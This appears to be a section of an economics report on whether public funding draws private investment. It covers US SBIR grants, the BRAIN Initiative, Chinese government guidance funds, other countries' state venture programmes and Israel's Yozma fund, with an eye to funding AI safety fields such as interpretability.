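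Comparing companies on either side of the cutoff also cannot show where the investors' money came from. Suppose the grants lead nine more winners to raise $2 million each. If the $18 million would otherwise have gone to solar companies that had not applied for a grant, the programme changed neither the total nor the direction of investment. Howell's estimate would be the same 9 points if the money would otherwise have gone to phone-app companies, which would change the direction, or would not have been invested at all, which would change the total.

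With the available data, Howell could test whether winners took money from losers, but not whether they took it from companies that had never applied or whether total investment in clean energy rose. Venture firms mostly invest close to home, so if winners were taking money from losers, the grant's measured effect should have been larger when both came from the same city. The effect was 12 percentage points in those competitions and 10 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

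The outcome measure is also crude. Howell recorded whether a company raised venture capital but not how much, because investors often keep the amount private. Some useful companies never seek venture capital. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) matched SBIR awards to venture investments and found that the two go to companies with very different strategies. The reviewers in Issues in Science and Technology warn that judging SBIR by venture capital undervalues energy and defence projects that investors avoid. The same measure would undervalue AI safety tools that only regulators need.

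### The US programmes since the 2026 law

Congress let the legal authority for both US programmes lapse on September 30, 2025, which froze billions of dollars in funding, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). On April 13, 2026, President Trump signed a law reviving them until September 30, 2031. Agencies must screen applicants more closely for foreign ties and, from the 2027 fiscal year, limit how many proposals one company can submit.

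The limit is aimed at companies that rely on repeated awards. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, Howell wrote that awards seemed to crowd out private investment among larger companies that won many of them. The reviewers in *Issues in Science and Technology* disagree, at least about defence, where they think repeat winners have often developed expertise that the government needs.

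In the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), the U.S. Congress also created awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a second-phase grant. Each company must match the award at least dollar for dollar with new private capital, money from another government programme, or both. Howell's evidence gives little support for such awards, since the gains she found came from small grants to young companies. The matching rule will also make crowding in harder to measure, because every company that matches its award privately will have new private money, even if it would have raised the same amount anyway. The Air Force offered matching funds in its later Open competitions, and Howell and colleagues found that an Open award attracted venture capital even when no match was available.

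When agencies choose winners for the new awards, they may consider whether private investors have underfunded a field. That could favour interpretability or the verification of AI claims. But a company in such a field will find private matching money especially hard to raise, so it may have to persuade a second government agency to provide the match instead.

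## Large public science programmes: the BRAIN Initiative and venture capital

A large research programme may persuade investors that a whole field is promising. Comparing grant winners with losers does not capture this effect. The best-studied case is the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to map the human brain, which President Obama announced in April 2013. By 2022 the government had spent more than $4.8 billion on it, mostly on university research and large public datasets. If investors moved into neurotechnology afterwards, few of them can have been responding to a particular company's award.

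*Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science* (Rezaei and Yao, 2025) comes closer than any other study to measuring whether public research money draws venture capital into a field.

### How the comparison works

Venture investment in most industries grew after 2013, so growth in neurotechnology alone would prove little. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the growth in a group that the programme did not affect. Suppose the average first round for a neurotechnology startup rose from $3 million before 2013 to $6 million afterwards, while the average for other healthcare startups rose from $4 million to $6 million. Neurotechnology rounds doubled and the others grew by half, so the estimated effect is 2 ÷ 1.5, or rounds about a third larger than they would have been. In simplified form, the calculation is

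log Y = β(N × P) + γN + T + C + e

where Y is the size of a funding round, N is 1 for a neurotechnology startup, P is 1 from 2013 on, T is a constant for each year, C covers traits such as industry and state, and e is everything else. The effect is β. The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme, an assumption that nobody can prove.

No standard industry code covers neurotechnology, so Rezaei and Yao identified neurotechnology startups by their patents. From 50,601 US startups that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2019, they selected those with a patent in any technical category whose title included a word such as "brain", "nerve" or "Alzheimer". This gave 755 companies, including the brain-implant maker Neuralink, and 88 percent of them were in healthcare. Rezaei and Yao compared them with all other venture-backed startups,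 other healthcare startups and other startups with patents.

### What changed after 2013

Neurotechnology companies became 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points more likely to have raised venture capital than other young companies with patents in similar technologies. Rezaei and Yao report that those that did raise it got 21 to 50 percent more per round, at valuations 23 to 41 percent higher. They read these percentages directly from logarithms, which understates the gains. The table converts their estimates properly and adds the comparison with patent holders, which uses figures from their conference slides.

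| Comparison group | First rounds | All rounds | Valuation, first rounds | Valuation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other venture-backed startups | 64% larger | 32% larger | 44% higher | 27% higher |
| Other healthcare startups | 48% larger | 24% larger | 52% higher | 26% higher |
| Other startups with patents | 37% larger | 16% larger | 26% higher | No clear difference |

The last row is probably the most reliable. A startup that first raised money in 2018 had only about five years to obtain the patent that would classify it as neurotechnology, and a well-funded company is more likely to do so. Other patent holders had to meet the same requirement, but healthcare startups in general did not. Rezaei and Yao also got consistent results when they classified companies by their business descriptions instead of their patents.

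These companies also became more likely to have a successful exit, meaning a stock market listing or a sale for more than twice the money invested. The chance rose by 9 to 13 percentage points relative to other startups, and exits came sooner.

Rezaei and Yao compared total venture investment in neurotechnology startups with public spending on the BRAIN Initiative. Venture investors put $17.8 billion into these startups from 2000 to 2012 and $67.6 billion from 2013 to 2022. If the field had only kept pace with healthcare, it would have received $62.2 billion in the second period. Rezaei and Yao credit the other $5.3 billion to the programme, or about $1.10 of venture money per public dollar. The same method gives about $2.50 of extra exit value per public dollar.

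These two figures are much weaker than the results for individual rounds, because they depend on a small difference between large totals. If neurotechnology would have outgrown the rest of healthcare by 9 percent over the decade anyway, the programme attracted no extra investment. Yizhou Xiao, the paper's discussant at a 2025 conference, noted in slides also titled *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science* that an increase of less than 10 percent in total investment is hard to reconcile with much larger rounds and a better chance of getting one. Xiao suggested that fewer neurotechnology startups may have formed, that another field such as gene therapy may have inflated the healthcare total, or that the estimate is wrong. The mismatch may also arise because Rezaei and Yao's main results give every round equal weight, whereas a few huge deals dominate the totals. The average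 round in their data was $9.9 million and the median $3 million.

Xiao also thought the returns looked low. Turning $1.10 into $2.50 over ten years is a gain of about 9 percent a year, compared with an average of about 18 percent for US venture funds. But many of the companies had not been sold by 2022, so it is too early to say that the extra money was badly invested.

### Why investors might have responded

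Rezaei and Yao argue that the programme made neurotechnology less uncertain in three ways, the first of which was by training people. About a tenth of the money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the programme's main funder, went explicitly to training researchers such as postdocs. After 2013, neurotechnology startups hired roughly twice as many inventors from universities as the comparison suggests they would have without the programme. They also became about 10 percentage points more likely to have an academic scientist in a senior post early on, though this gain was not statistically significant when Rezaei and Yao compared them only with healthcare startups or patent holders.

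The second channel is patents. Neurotechnology startups filed about 1.7 times as many patents as expected and 1.9 times as many highly cited patents. The third channel is a closer link with AI and data tools. About 46 percent of the programme's NIH grants mentioned terms such as "machine learning" or "large datasets", compared with 15 percent of other NIH neuroscience grants. Neurotechnology startups founded later were also more likely to work with AI, robotics or wearable devices.

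Xiao's simpler explanation was that the government paid for the early research, which made startups cheaper to run and could make otherwise unprofitable projects profitable. The larger rounds count somewhat against this, since a company whose early work is already paid for should need less money. But investors may have spent the savings on more ambitious products, and the data cannot rule that out.

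If the programme was responsible, startups closer to it should have gained more. Rezaei and Yao found that startups employing a scientist who had published programme-funded research raised rounds about twice as large as those of other neurotechnology startups, at valuations about 2.4 times as high. But only 49 companies had hired such a scientist, and well-funded companies can more easily afford to hire one. Startups in states with more BRAIN grants also raised more, but many of those states probably also have more venture investors.

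The third measure of closeness used a language model to classify which patents drew on the programme's research. Startups with more such patents raised larger rounds but did not have clearly higher valuations. The model classed 66 percent of neurotechnology startups' patents as influenced by the programme, which is probably an overestimate. Rezaei and Yao trained it to distinguish the programme's papers, all published in 2014 or later, from other neuroscience papers published between 2009 and 2013, so it may have learned partly to distinguish new neuroscience from old.

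### Did the programme cause the change?

Before 2013, funding rounds and valuations in neurotechnology followed the same trend as those of other healthcare startups. They rose sharply in 2013, before the programme had produced any research. Rezaei and Yao take this as a sign that investors were acting on the government's commitment and expected breakthroughs to follow. If so, investors were responding almost entirely to the funding signal. But some of the deals that closed in 2013 must have been under way before the announcement.

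Rezaei and Yao tested the timing more closely with listed companies, using estimates of each new patent's stock-market value. They compared brain-related patents with similar ones that the same company filed in the same year, some granted before April 2013 and some after. The brain-related patents became about 8 percent more valuable relative to the others after the announcement. They did not attract more citations, so they were probably no better than before. Patents took about three and a half years to be approved, so companies could not have timed their applications around the announcement.

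This is good evidence that a boom was not already under way. Drug companies had been cutting neuroscience research because so many projects failed. But a field in a slump can recover without help, and the timing tests cannot rule out a recovery that happened to begin in 2013.

AI could also have attracted investors to neurotechnology. The results held when Rezaei and Yao left out startups that used AI or large datasets, and their sample ends before the boom that followed ChatGPT. They also compared neurotechnology startups with cancer startups from 2010 to 2015, stopping there because the government started a similar programme for cancer in 2016. Neurotechnology startups still raised larger first rounds at higher valuations, but the difference in investment across all rounds was not statistically significant.

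The possibility that a scientific advance encouraged both the government and investors is harder to dismiss. The programme grew out of a 2011 workshop on neuroscience and nanoscience, and its founders argued that researchers had to observe many brain cells together instead of one or a few. If better instruments were making that possible, investors might have noticed without any announcement. Rezaei and Yao study only one programme in one field, so anything else that happened to neurotechnology in 2013 affected all 755 companies at once, and adding more companies would not separate those effects from the programme's.

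The programme may also have affected the comparison group. Xiao pointed out that it could have drawn researchers and money away from other healthcare companies. For example, if neurotechnology investment rose by 10 percent and the programme cut investment elsewhere in healthcare by 5 percent, the estimated gain would be almost 16 percent.

### What happens when public money falls

Funding cuts provide another test, and there are more of them to study. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) followed people who worked on research grants at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. It identified 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered, which suggests that the cuts came from budget politics rather than a loss of scientific promise. It then compared about 1,300 researchers who depended on these programmes with 16,700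 whose programmes had no such cut.

A funding cut reduced a researcher's chance of starting or joining a newly founded high-tech company by about 80 percent of the average rate, with graduate students and postdocs most affected. Because the results cover 61 cuts, a coincidence in one field would affect them far less than it would affect the BRAIN study. However, the average rate is only 0.23 percent a year, or about three in 1,300 people, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

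Researchers whose funding was cut published about 15 percent less, and most of the lost papers were basic research. However, they became about twice as likely to be named on a patent, although the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. In fields that received any private funding, that funding rose by 29 percent, which made up for only part of the cut.

Babina and colleagues think contracts explain the difference. A company that sponsors university research usually claims rights to the results, while a federal grant generally leaves researchers free to build a business on them. Federal money seems to crowd out some corporate sponsorship while producing more startups for venture investors to fund. Someone who counted only corporate spending on university research would miss that venture funding and conclude that public money reduces private investment.

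An increase in patents after a funding cut may not last. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that after the US military withdrew from university research in the 1970s, defence patents that drew on science at first increased in the most affected fields but declined in the long run. Universities also trained fewer PhDs.

In 2025, when the US government froze or cut billions in university funding, venture investors nearly doubled their first investments in new university spinoffs to $690 million, according to the news site Semafor. One investor attributed further growth in 2026 partly to the loss of federal money. These events seem to contradict Babina and colleagues, but venture investment was booming generally. The spinoffs also came out of research funded years earlier, so any shortage of new companies would take time to appear.

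The BRAIN Initiative's NIH budget also fell, from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Congress provided more for 2026, but The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported that the expiry of a law would remove $195 million the following year. Even so, investors quoted by the trade publication Neurotech Reports in 2026 said that money for neurotechnology was still increasing. Investors who needed a government signal in 2013 may no longer need one now that the field has products and customers.

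### How much of this applies to AI safety

Interpretability has a lot in common with neuroscience in 2013. Much of it is basic research, few people have the training, and shared tools and datasets would help every company in the field. A public programme could fund the research, train people, and build the tools and datasets, although governments have so far spent far less on AI safety than on the BRAIN Initiative. The people it trained might also prefer jobs at large AI developers to founding startups, whereas neuroscientists were probably less tempted by jobs at large companies.

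The choice of goal matters too. The BRAIN Initiative's goal came from proposals by leading neuroscientists and was fairly concrete. A few months later, the European Union began the Human Brain Project, which had the much more ambitious aim of simulating a brain. In 2014, 750 researchers signed a letter criticising the project's narrow focus and threatening a boycott. Rezaei and Yao judge that the project had little effect on European neuroscience. AI safety researchers do such different kinds of work that they might find it hard to agree on one goal.

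The largest difference is the market, since millions of people have Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease and health systems will pay for a treatment that works. Healthcare companies bought 142 of the 159 neurotechnology startups acquired after the programme began. Xiao separates uncertainty about whether research will succeed from uncertainty about its uses, and thinks the BRAIN Initiative was low in both, which makes it unusually applied for basic science. AI security might be similar, but ambitious interpretability looks uncertain in both respects, and demand for verifying AI claims is uncertain too. Rezaei and Yao leave open whether a programme like this would attract investors to a field where demand is less certain.

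## China's government guidance funds and private investment in AI

The BRAIN Initiative paid for research and left the companies to private investors, whereas Chinese governments also buy shares in companies through guidance funds. Beraja and colleagues found that the 1,863 funds in their study had $912 billion in capital by mid-2023, and that they invested about as much each year as the United States spent on all its industrial policies. China is therefore the largest test of whether private money follows a state investor, but the results are hard to interpret because much of the other investors' money also belongs to the state.

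### How a guidance fund is built

A city that starts a guidance fund contributes tax revenue or money from land sales and asks others to invest too. Officials call the other money "social capital", which can come from state-owned companies and state banks as well as private investors. This definition is from a translator's note in the English edition of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025), rules issued by China's cabinet. Suppose a city puts 300 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion, and a state bank and a state-owned power company supply the rest. The city can report that each yuan it contributed attracted more than two yuan of social capital, although no private investor took part.

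Government funds invested 73 percent of their money through other funds, known as sub-funds, whose managers raise more capital and choose the companies. Beraja and colleagues had to follow ownership records through up to four layers to link over 90 percent of the money to companies that produce goods or services. Sub-funds let a city use professional investors' judgment, but officials then have less say in which companies get the money.

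Most funds have rules about which stage of company they may back, as well as which regions and industries. The requirement to invest locally suits officials who want to raise local growth and, in some cases, to enrich themselves. In May 2025, Xiamen's city government published typical terms for two funds of 5 billion yuan each. One is for biomedicine, AI, drones and similar industries. In the other, at least 30 percent must go directly to seed and startup companies, and the city may supply up to 70 percent of the capital. If the city supplies the full 70 percent, other investors contribute only 0.43 yuan for each yuan of city money.

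### The AI companies that state funds chose

Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. To identify AI companies, Beraja and colleagues searched the business descriptions of 80 million registered firms for terms such as "machine learning" and broader ones such as "big data" and "automation", and found 1.4 million matches. Many of these firms probably do little that a researcher would call AI, and firms hoping for state money have a reason to mention AI in their descriptions.

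Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces have almost none. The geographic distribution of government funds is much closer to that of AI companies, though poor provinces have somewhat more than their share. A state fund in an inland province therefore has little private investment to crowd out.

The state funds also chose companies that had produced less software. Before their first investment, these companies had produced only about one more product than unfunded companies, while the companies private funds chose had produced about three more. The state-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500 percent by 2023, compared with about 400 percent for the privately backed companies. Beraja and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the view that state funds mostly waste money or reward friends.

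Percentage growth, however, makes the state funds look better because their companies started with fewer products. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from four to nineteen grows by only 375 percent but adds three times as many products. Privately funded companies stayed well ahead in total output, ending up with about fourteen more products than similar unfunded companies, compared with about six more for state-funded companies. Either kind of fund may have picked companies that were going to grow anyway.

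### When private funds came second

Of the 9,623 companies with state money, 4,115 also had private money, and the state invested first in about 71 percent of these. This is weak evidence that state investment attracts private investment, because state funds are often required to invest early. If state funds usually invest in a company's second year and private funds in its fourth, the state will invest first in most companies even if private investors ignore it. The 4,115 also exclude companies that took state money and never attracted a private fund, and an estimate of crowding in has to count them.

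Another comparison in the study does count them. It covers 6,679 AI companies that took state money before any private money. Of these, 53 percent later raised money from private funds. Beraja and colleagues compared companies that a government fund had chosen directly with companies that it had reached through other funds. They also separated "hometown" funds, based in the same place as the company, from funds based elsewhere. The table shows how much more or less likely each group was to raise private money, in percentage points, than companies that a fund from elsewhere had reached indirectly.

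| Kind of state investment | All companies | Less software than average | More software than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, hometown fund | +21 | +23 | +14 |
| Direct, fund from elsewhere | +17 | +18 | +11 |
| Indirect, hometown fund | +7 | +8 | +5 |

Indirect investment also brings a company money, so Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors valued the explicit choice of a company rather than the cash. The larger differences among companies with little software fit this conclusion, since investors had less other information about them. This is the certification described earlier, which Howell found no sign of at the US Department of Energy.

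The evidence for it is much weaker than Howell's evidence against it. The comparison adjusts for a company's province and the year it started, but not for how much money it received. If direct investments were larger, they may have paid for better products, and private investors may have responded to those products. Officials may also have chosen companies that were already negotiating with private funds.

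Even if private investors did respond to the state's choice, they may have learned more about politics than about technology. Beraja and colleagues suggest that officials may be good at finding companies that fit future policies. A private fund that follows those officials may be counting on permits or on state contracts, such as those for facial recognition software. The state's choice would still be a funding signal, but a weak one in countries where officials have less control over a company's future. Beraja and colleagues cannot say which mechanism is at work. They doubt that it is mainly local favouritism, because when a company had little software, private investors responded about as strongly to distant governments as to hometown ones. They do not rule out more complex forms of corruption.

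This evidence does not show whether the state steered private money into AI. AI took almost the same share of government and private funds' money, and four of the five largest sectors were the same for both, but this could be true with or without the state's influence. A researcher could test for that influence by checking whether private investment shifted toward AI more in provinces where state AI funds arrived early than in provinces where they arrived late. The similar portfolios suggest that state funds mainly made up for a lack of private investment in certain regions rather than in certain fields, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to move money toward a neglected subject.

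Beraja and colleagues are cautious about drawing general lessons, since many countries lack the barriers to movement and the opaque policymaking that make a Chinese state fund's investments informative to private investors. They want more evidence on whether the resulting innovation in China was worth the money and whether other policies would have achieved more. They also warn that officials with so much discretion may abuse it. Some of their data come from funds' voluntary disclosures, which may overrepresent prominent, late-stage and successful deals.

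### Fund managers who would rather not have state money

A guidance fund that works through sub-funds needs good managers to accept its money. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested whether managers want government money. In late 2019, working with the data company Zero2IPO, they asked 688 venture capital and private equity firms in China, which together managed nearly $1 trillion, to rate potential limited partners from 1 to 10.

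Each firm rated twenty invented investors. A program assembled their descriptions at random from phrases in descriptions of real investors, covering traits such as size, location and preferred industries. Four in five descriptions included a line on the investor's background, and seven of the eleven possible lines mentioned a tie to the government, such as ownership by a provincial state company. Because the program assigned these ties at random, differences in traits such as industry or region could not explain a low rating for investors with government ties. Firms were asked to assume that every investor was already interested in them. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

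Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, from an average of about 6.4. This is a small effect, about 6 percent of a standard deviation. Colonnelli and colleagues estimate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million in investment to avoid such ties. That estimate depends on how managers rated the investor's size, and the researchers acknowledge that their design does not measure magnitudes precisely.

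Private managers rated state investors 0.17 points lower, and the dislike was strongest among the best performers. Partly state-owned managers showed no such dislike. Ties to the central government lowered an investor's rating by 0.33 points and ties to a province by 0.11, but ties to a local government made no clear difference. When the researchers surveyed 361 of the same firms again in 2021, the firms ranked interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of state investors and help from local government as the main advantage.

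Limited partners, unlike fund managers, preferred partnerships with state investors. In a parallel experiment, 312 limited partners rated hypothetical fund managers, and those with existing state investors scored 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any trait. This is better evidence of a funding signal than the order of investments, because the experiment assigned state backing at random. More than three quarters of these limited partners were at least partly state-owned, though private ones gave similar answers. Colonnelli and colleagues suggest that state investors add value to a partnership but also take a large share of it, which would explain why other investors welcome them and managers do not.

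Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese companies that had already taken state money, while Colonnelli and colleagues studied which investors Chinese fund managers would prefer. Together, the studies suggest one reason why private investors followed indirect state investments less often. If the best private managers avoid state money, sub-funds will tend to have weaker managers, and other investors will learn less from their choices. Nobody has tested this link, but the market data fit it. State investors put a disproportionate share of their money with managers that were partly state-owned, and those managers reported median returns of about 23 percent a year, against 31 percent for private ones.

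In the same data, state and private money are hard to separate. Over a third of active fund managers and half of all limited partners had some state ownership, and the state-owned limited partners each invested about six times as much as the others. Beraja and colleagues do not describe checking private funds for state backers, so some of the private investors that followed the state may have been investing state money.

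### A market that is now mostly state money

The managers in the 2019 experiment were larger and more successful than most, and they could often choose their investors. Few managers can do so now. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone, cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

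The state's rising share does not by itself show crowding out, because the share can rise when private commitments fall or when state commitments grow. Suppose state investors committed 79 of every 100 yuan in 2021. For their share to pass 90 percent in 2025 with state commitments unchanged, private commitments would have had to fall from 21 yuan to less than 9. With private commitments unchanged, state commitments would have had to rise to more than 189 yuan. Chen describes some of both, as Western venture firms and wealthy Chinese investors retreated while the state expanded. At the very least, state money did not attract enough private money to replace what left.

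Private firms now follow the state partly because it has the money. Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reports that CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm whose investors include GE, Samsung and BASF, agreed in November 2026 to start yuan funds with development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang. Both partners are local governments, the kind that managers in the experiment minded least. The firm's founder said they supply patient capital and places to use new products. Agreements like these may well steer private investment, but toward particular cities at least as much as toward particular technologies.

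### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Some people close to the government have made similar criticisms. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, a China Securities Journal article (Yang, 2025), quotes He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, as saying that government funds overlapped heavily and attracted too little social capital. By He Jie's figures, more than 2,000 of these funds managed about 4.5 trillion yuan in mid-2024.

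The State Council addressed these complaints in January 2025, in the first national guidelines for such funds. It told the funds to concentrate on areas where the market works poorly and to avoid crowding out social capital. Local governments may no longer set up funds to lure companies from their neighbours, and the State Council encouraged them to reduce or drop the share that funds must invest locally. It also told officials not to interfere in particular investments, and not to judge a fund by the loss on one project or in one year. Fujian's finance department wrote the rule on interference into its provincial regulations that May. Under those regulations, government departments generally do not take part in investment decisions or name projects, in contrast with the government veto that Beraja and colleagues describe.

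The State Council's policy could help or hurt private investment. If managers avoid state money because officials interfere, less interference should bring better managers into state funds. But the State Council also encouraged venture funds to work through sub-funds, and private investors have been less likely to follow sub-funds' investments than those a government makes directly. A government may therefore have to choose between sending a strong signal and attracting better managers.

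Later rules limit what a local government can do on its own. Trial measures that several ministries issued in December 2025 require each fund to name its target industries, which must fit national plans and the encouraged categories in national catalogues. According to the credit-rating agency Dagong, the State Council said in June 2026 that counties should in principle start no new government funds, and that governments should merge funds that duplicate one another or perform badly.

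The central government launched its own fund on December 26, 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The fund will last twenty years, about twice as long as an ordinary venture fund, and at least 70 percent of its money is for seed and early-stage companies. It has no local investment quota. The finance ministry will judge it on policy results and compliance instead of short-term profit, according to Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. The central government's 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) goes to three regional funds, which officials expect to invest in more than 600 sub-funds. Each regional fund already exceeds 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025).

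The fund is supposed to reach 1 trillion yuan, with nine yuan from other sources for each yuan from the central government. Much of that other money will probably come from local governments, state companies and state banks. If the completed fund had the same mix of investors as China's private equity market in 2025, private investors would supply less than 100 billion yuan, or under one yuan for each yuan from the central government.

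The national fund's effect on private investment may be easier to study. The fund will invest only in companies valued at up to 500 million yuan, and at most 50 million yuan in each deal, according to The Edge Singapore. Researchers could compare how much private money companies on either side of the valuation limit raise later. The comparison would be less reliable if companies accepted lower valuations to qualify.

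### What the AI funds of 2026 are for

Local funds show most clearly which directions Chinese governments favour within AI. In a round-up of new funds from one week of September 2026, Yao (2026), in *一周产业基金*, listed six with a stated purpose:

| Fund | Planned size | Listed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Shenyang AI industry fund | 1 billion yuan | Embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and AI in manufacturing |
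| Shenzhen Pingshan fund | 2 billion yuan | AI and robotics, information technology, advanced equipment and instruments |
| Shenzhen Nanshan fund | 1 billion yuan | AI, advanced manufacturing |
| Fujian seed fund | 1 billion yuan | Emerging and future industries |
| Hunan measuring-instruments fund | 1 billion yuan | Smart scales, sensors and related manufacturing |
| Xiamen Haiyi fund | 2 billion yuan | New materials, flat-panel displays, electronics |

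None of the six mentions AI safety, interpretability or verification, and neither did the officials who listed the national fund's first investment areas, which range from chips and quantum technology to brain-computer interfaces and AI in general. One week of announcements is a small sample, and a fund for "AI" could invest in a company that tests or secures models without using the word "safety". China also funds some AI safety research through grants. Even so, a private investor would learn from these lists that officials want robots and smarter factories, but would learn nothing about their interest in safety.

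State funds can back narrow subjects, so a need for broad themes does not explain why these subjects are missing. Hunan's fund exists largely to support an industrial park for weighing instruments in Hengyang, and Shenyang built its AI fund around the city's equipment makers, drug companies and car plants. Local funds choose industries that already have factories and jobs nearby, and AI safety has hardly any of either. A national fund with a twenty-year life would suit AI safety better, but only if officials decided to list it as a subject.

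## Government venture funds in other countries

Most governments outside China also put public money into startups, but they usually have less say over which companies get it. Bai and colleagues collected details of 755 national programmes active between 1995 and 2019. In the 2010s these programmes had a combined budget of about $156 billion a year, slightly more than the $153 billion that venture funds invested worldwide each year.

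Without loans and other debt programmes, the public figure falls to just over $90 billion. The data leave out European Union programmes and those run by provinces and cities, which include most of the Chinese funds described above. Private venture capital has since grown so much that the public share is probably far smaller now.

### Governments that wait for a private investor

In 43 percent of the programmes, a company could get public money only if it also raised private money. This matching rule reverses the usual funding signal, because officials learn from the private investor's choice that a company is worth backing. In 35 percent of the programmes, private investors sat on the committee that chose the companies.

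Bai and colleagues tested when governments bring in private investors. Programmes for young companies were about 8 percent more likely to involve private investors. The model described earlier predicts this, because investors' advice helps young companies most. A rise of one standard deviation in a government's effectiveness score was associated with an 18 to 24 percent increase in private investors' involvement. Matching rules accounted for most of both results.

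These comparisons follow each country over time, so a permanent trait such as its legal system cannot explain the results. But a country that improves its administration usually changes other things too. The result for young companies also disappears when larger programmes are given more weight.

A third result, more relevant to steering research, is that these governments tended to follow private investors into an industry. When venture investment in an industry rose, the government was more likely to run a joint programme for that industry the following year. Bai and colleagues think this is because a larger private market makes it easier to find a suitable partner for each company.

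The programmes may still have been useful. US patent applications by a country's residents rose about three years after the country started a programme, with no sign of a rise beforehand. That result covers programmes with and without private partners, so it does not show that matching helped.

### Do companies with both kinds of backer do better?

Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, compared companies backed by public funds, private funds or both. Companies with both raised more than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only public ones. Companies with both were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or be acquired, largely because they had more money. Countries and periods with more public venture capital had more venture-backed companies and more money per company. Brander and colleagues concluded that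 public funds mostly add to private investment.

The first finding does not establish that government funds increase private investment. Suppose one company raises $10 million from private funds, while a similar one raises $8 million from private funds and $4 million from a public fund. The second company has more money in total but less from private investors. The evidence on whole markets is more convincing, although governments may have expanded their funds where private investors were already becoming more interested.

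An earlier version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), suggests that results depend on how much of a company's funding is public. It covered 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 19 percent of those with some public money had a successful exit, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The advantage was limited to companies that got less than half of their money from public sources. Companies that depended mostly on public money did worse than privately funded ones, especially if they had raised it when private capital was plentiful. The advantage also appeared only with funds that the government supported, for example through tax credits or matching money, and not with funds it owned.

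Brander and colleagues tried to rule out that public funds simply chose better companies. They used the amount of public venture capital available in each country and year, which no single company can influence. But they found that public funds had a smaller share of the market when private capital was plentiful, and plentiful capital may itself affect a company's chances. The finding about the effect of a large public share is less secure than the main one because the published abstract does not mention it.

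Andonov, Li and Smeets reached a less favourable conclusion in *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?* (2025). They followed 344 government-backed institutions, such as the European Investment Fund and France's Bpifrance, through 33,106 deals between 1995 and 2021. These institutions took part in one in six venture deals, mostly as limited partners in private funds. The companies they backed grew and patented at about the same rate as similar companies with conventional investors. In later rounds, the publicly backed companies raised more from other public institutions and less from conventional investors.

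The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Brander and colleagues measured how much a company raised from all investors, while Andonov and colleagues looked at who invested next. A company can raise more in total and still attract less private money. Andonov and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect, since officials and fund managers choose companies for reasons that databases do not record.

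Direct investments were an exception, because companies that public institutions chose themselves went on to attract more money from commercial investors. Beraja and colleagues found the same pattern in China. But few institutions have the staff to invest directly, so the result may reflect the skill of those few. City and regional institutions did worst, partly because they had fewer companies to choose from, which is a reason for caution about local investment quotas.

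Other work supports pairing government funds with private ones. An OECD working paper, *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation-driven entrepreneurship?*, found that companies with government backing were riskier and raised less follow-on money, but the gap narrowed considerably when private funds invested too. *Study of The Relationship Between Public and Private Venture Capitalists in France* (Labbe, 2021) reports that earlier studies mostly found joint deals do best when a private fund leads. Some British researchers think such studies are unfair to public funds because they judge programmes that governments have since redesigned.

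### Israel sold its share to the investors

In the early 1990s, Israeli universities produced inventions that seldom reached the market, and the country had few experienced venture capitalists. The government created the Yozma fund in 1993 with $100 million. According to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*, Yozma invested in ten new private funds, each of which had to include new Israeli venture capitalists, a foreign venture firm, and an Israeli bank or investment company. Yozma supplied up to 40 percent of each fund, to a maximum of $8 million, according to Globes' *Venture Capital and Diversified Funds*. The private partners supplied the rest and chose the companies. Yozma invested another $20 million directly in startups, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network.

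The private partners could also buy the state's share at its original cost plus interest. Accounts differ on whether they could do so during the first five years or only afterwards.

Suppose a fund has $12 million from private partners and $8 million from the state, and triples in value to $60 million in five years. Without an option to buy the state's share, the private partners own $36 million, a profit of $24 million. With an option to buy it at cost plus 5 percent a year, they pay $10.2 million for shares worth $24 million, and their profit rises to almost $38 million. If the fund falls to $10 million instead, they don't use the option and lose half their money, as they would have without it.

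The option rewarded success without protecting investors from failure, so the partners had an incentive to choose companies carefully. Israel weakened this incentive by separately offering guarantees to foreign investors. The option also gave the government a way to exit the funds. The private partners in most of them exercised the option, and by 2000 Israel's venture capital was almost entirely private.

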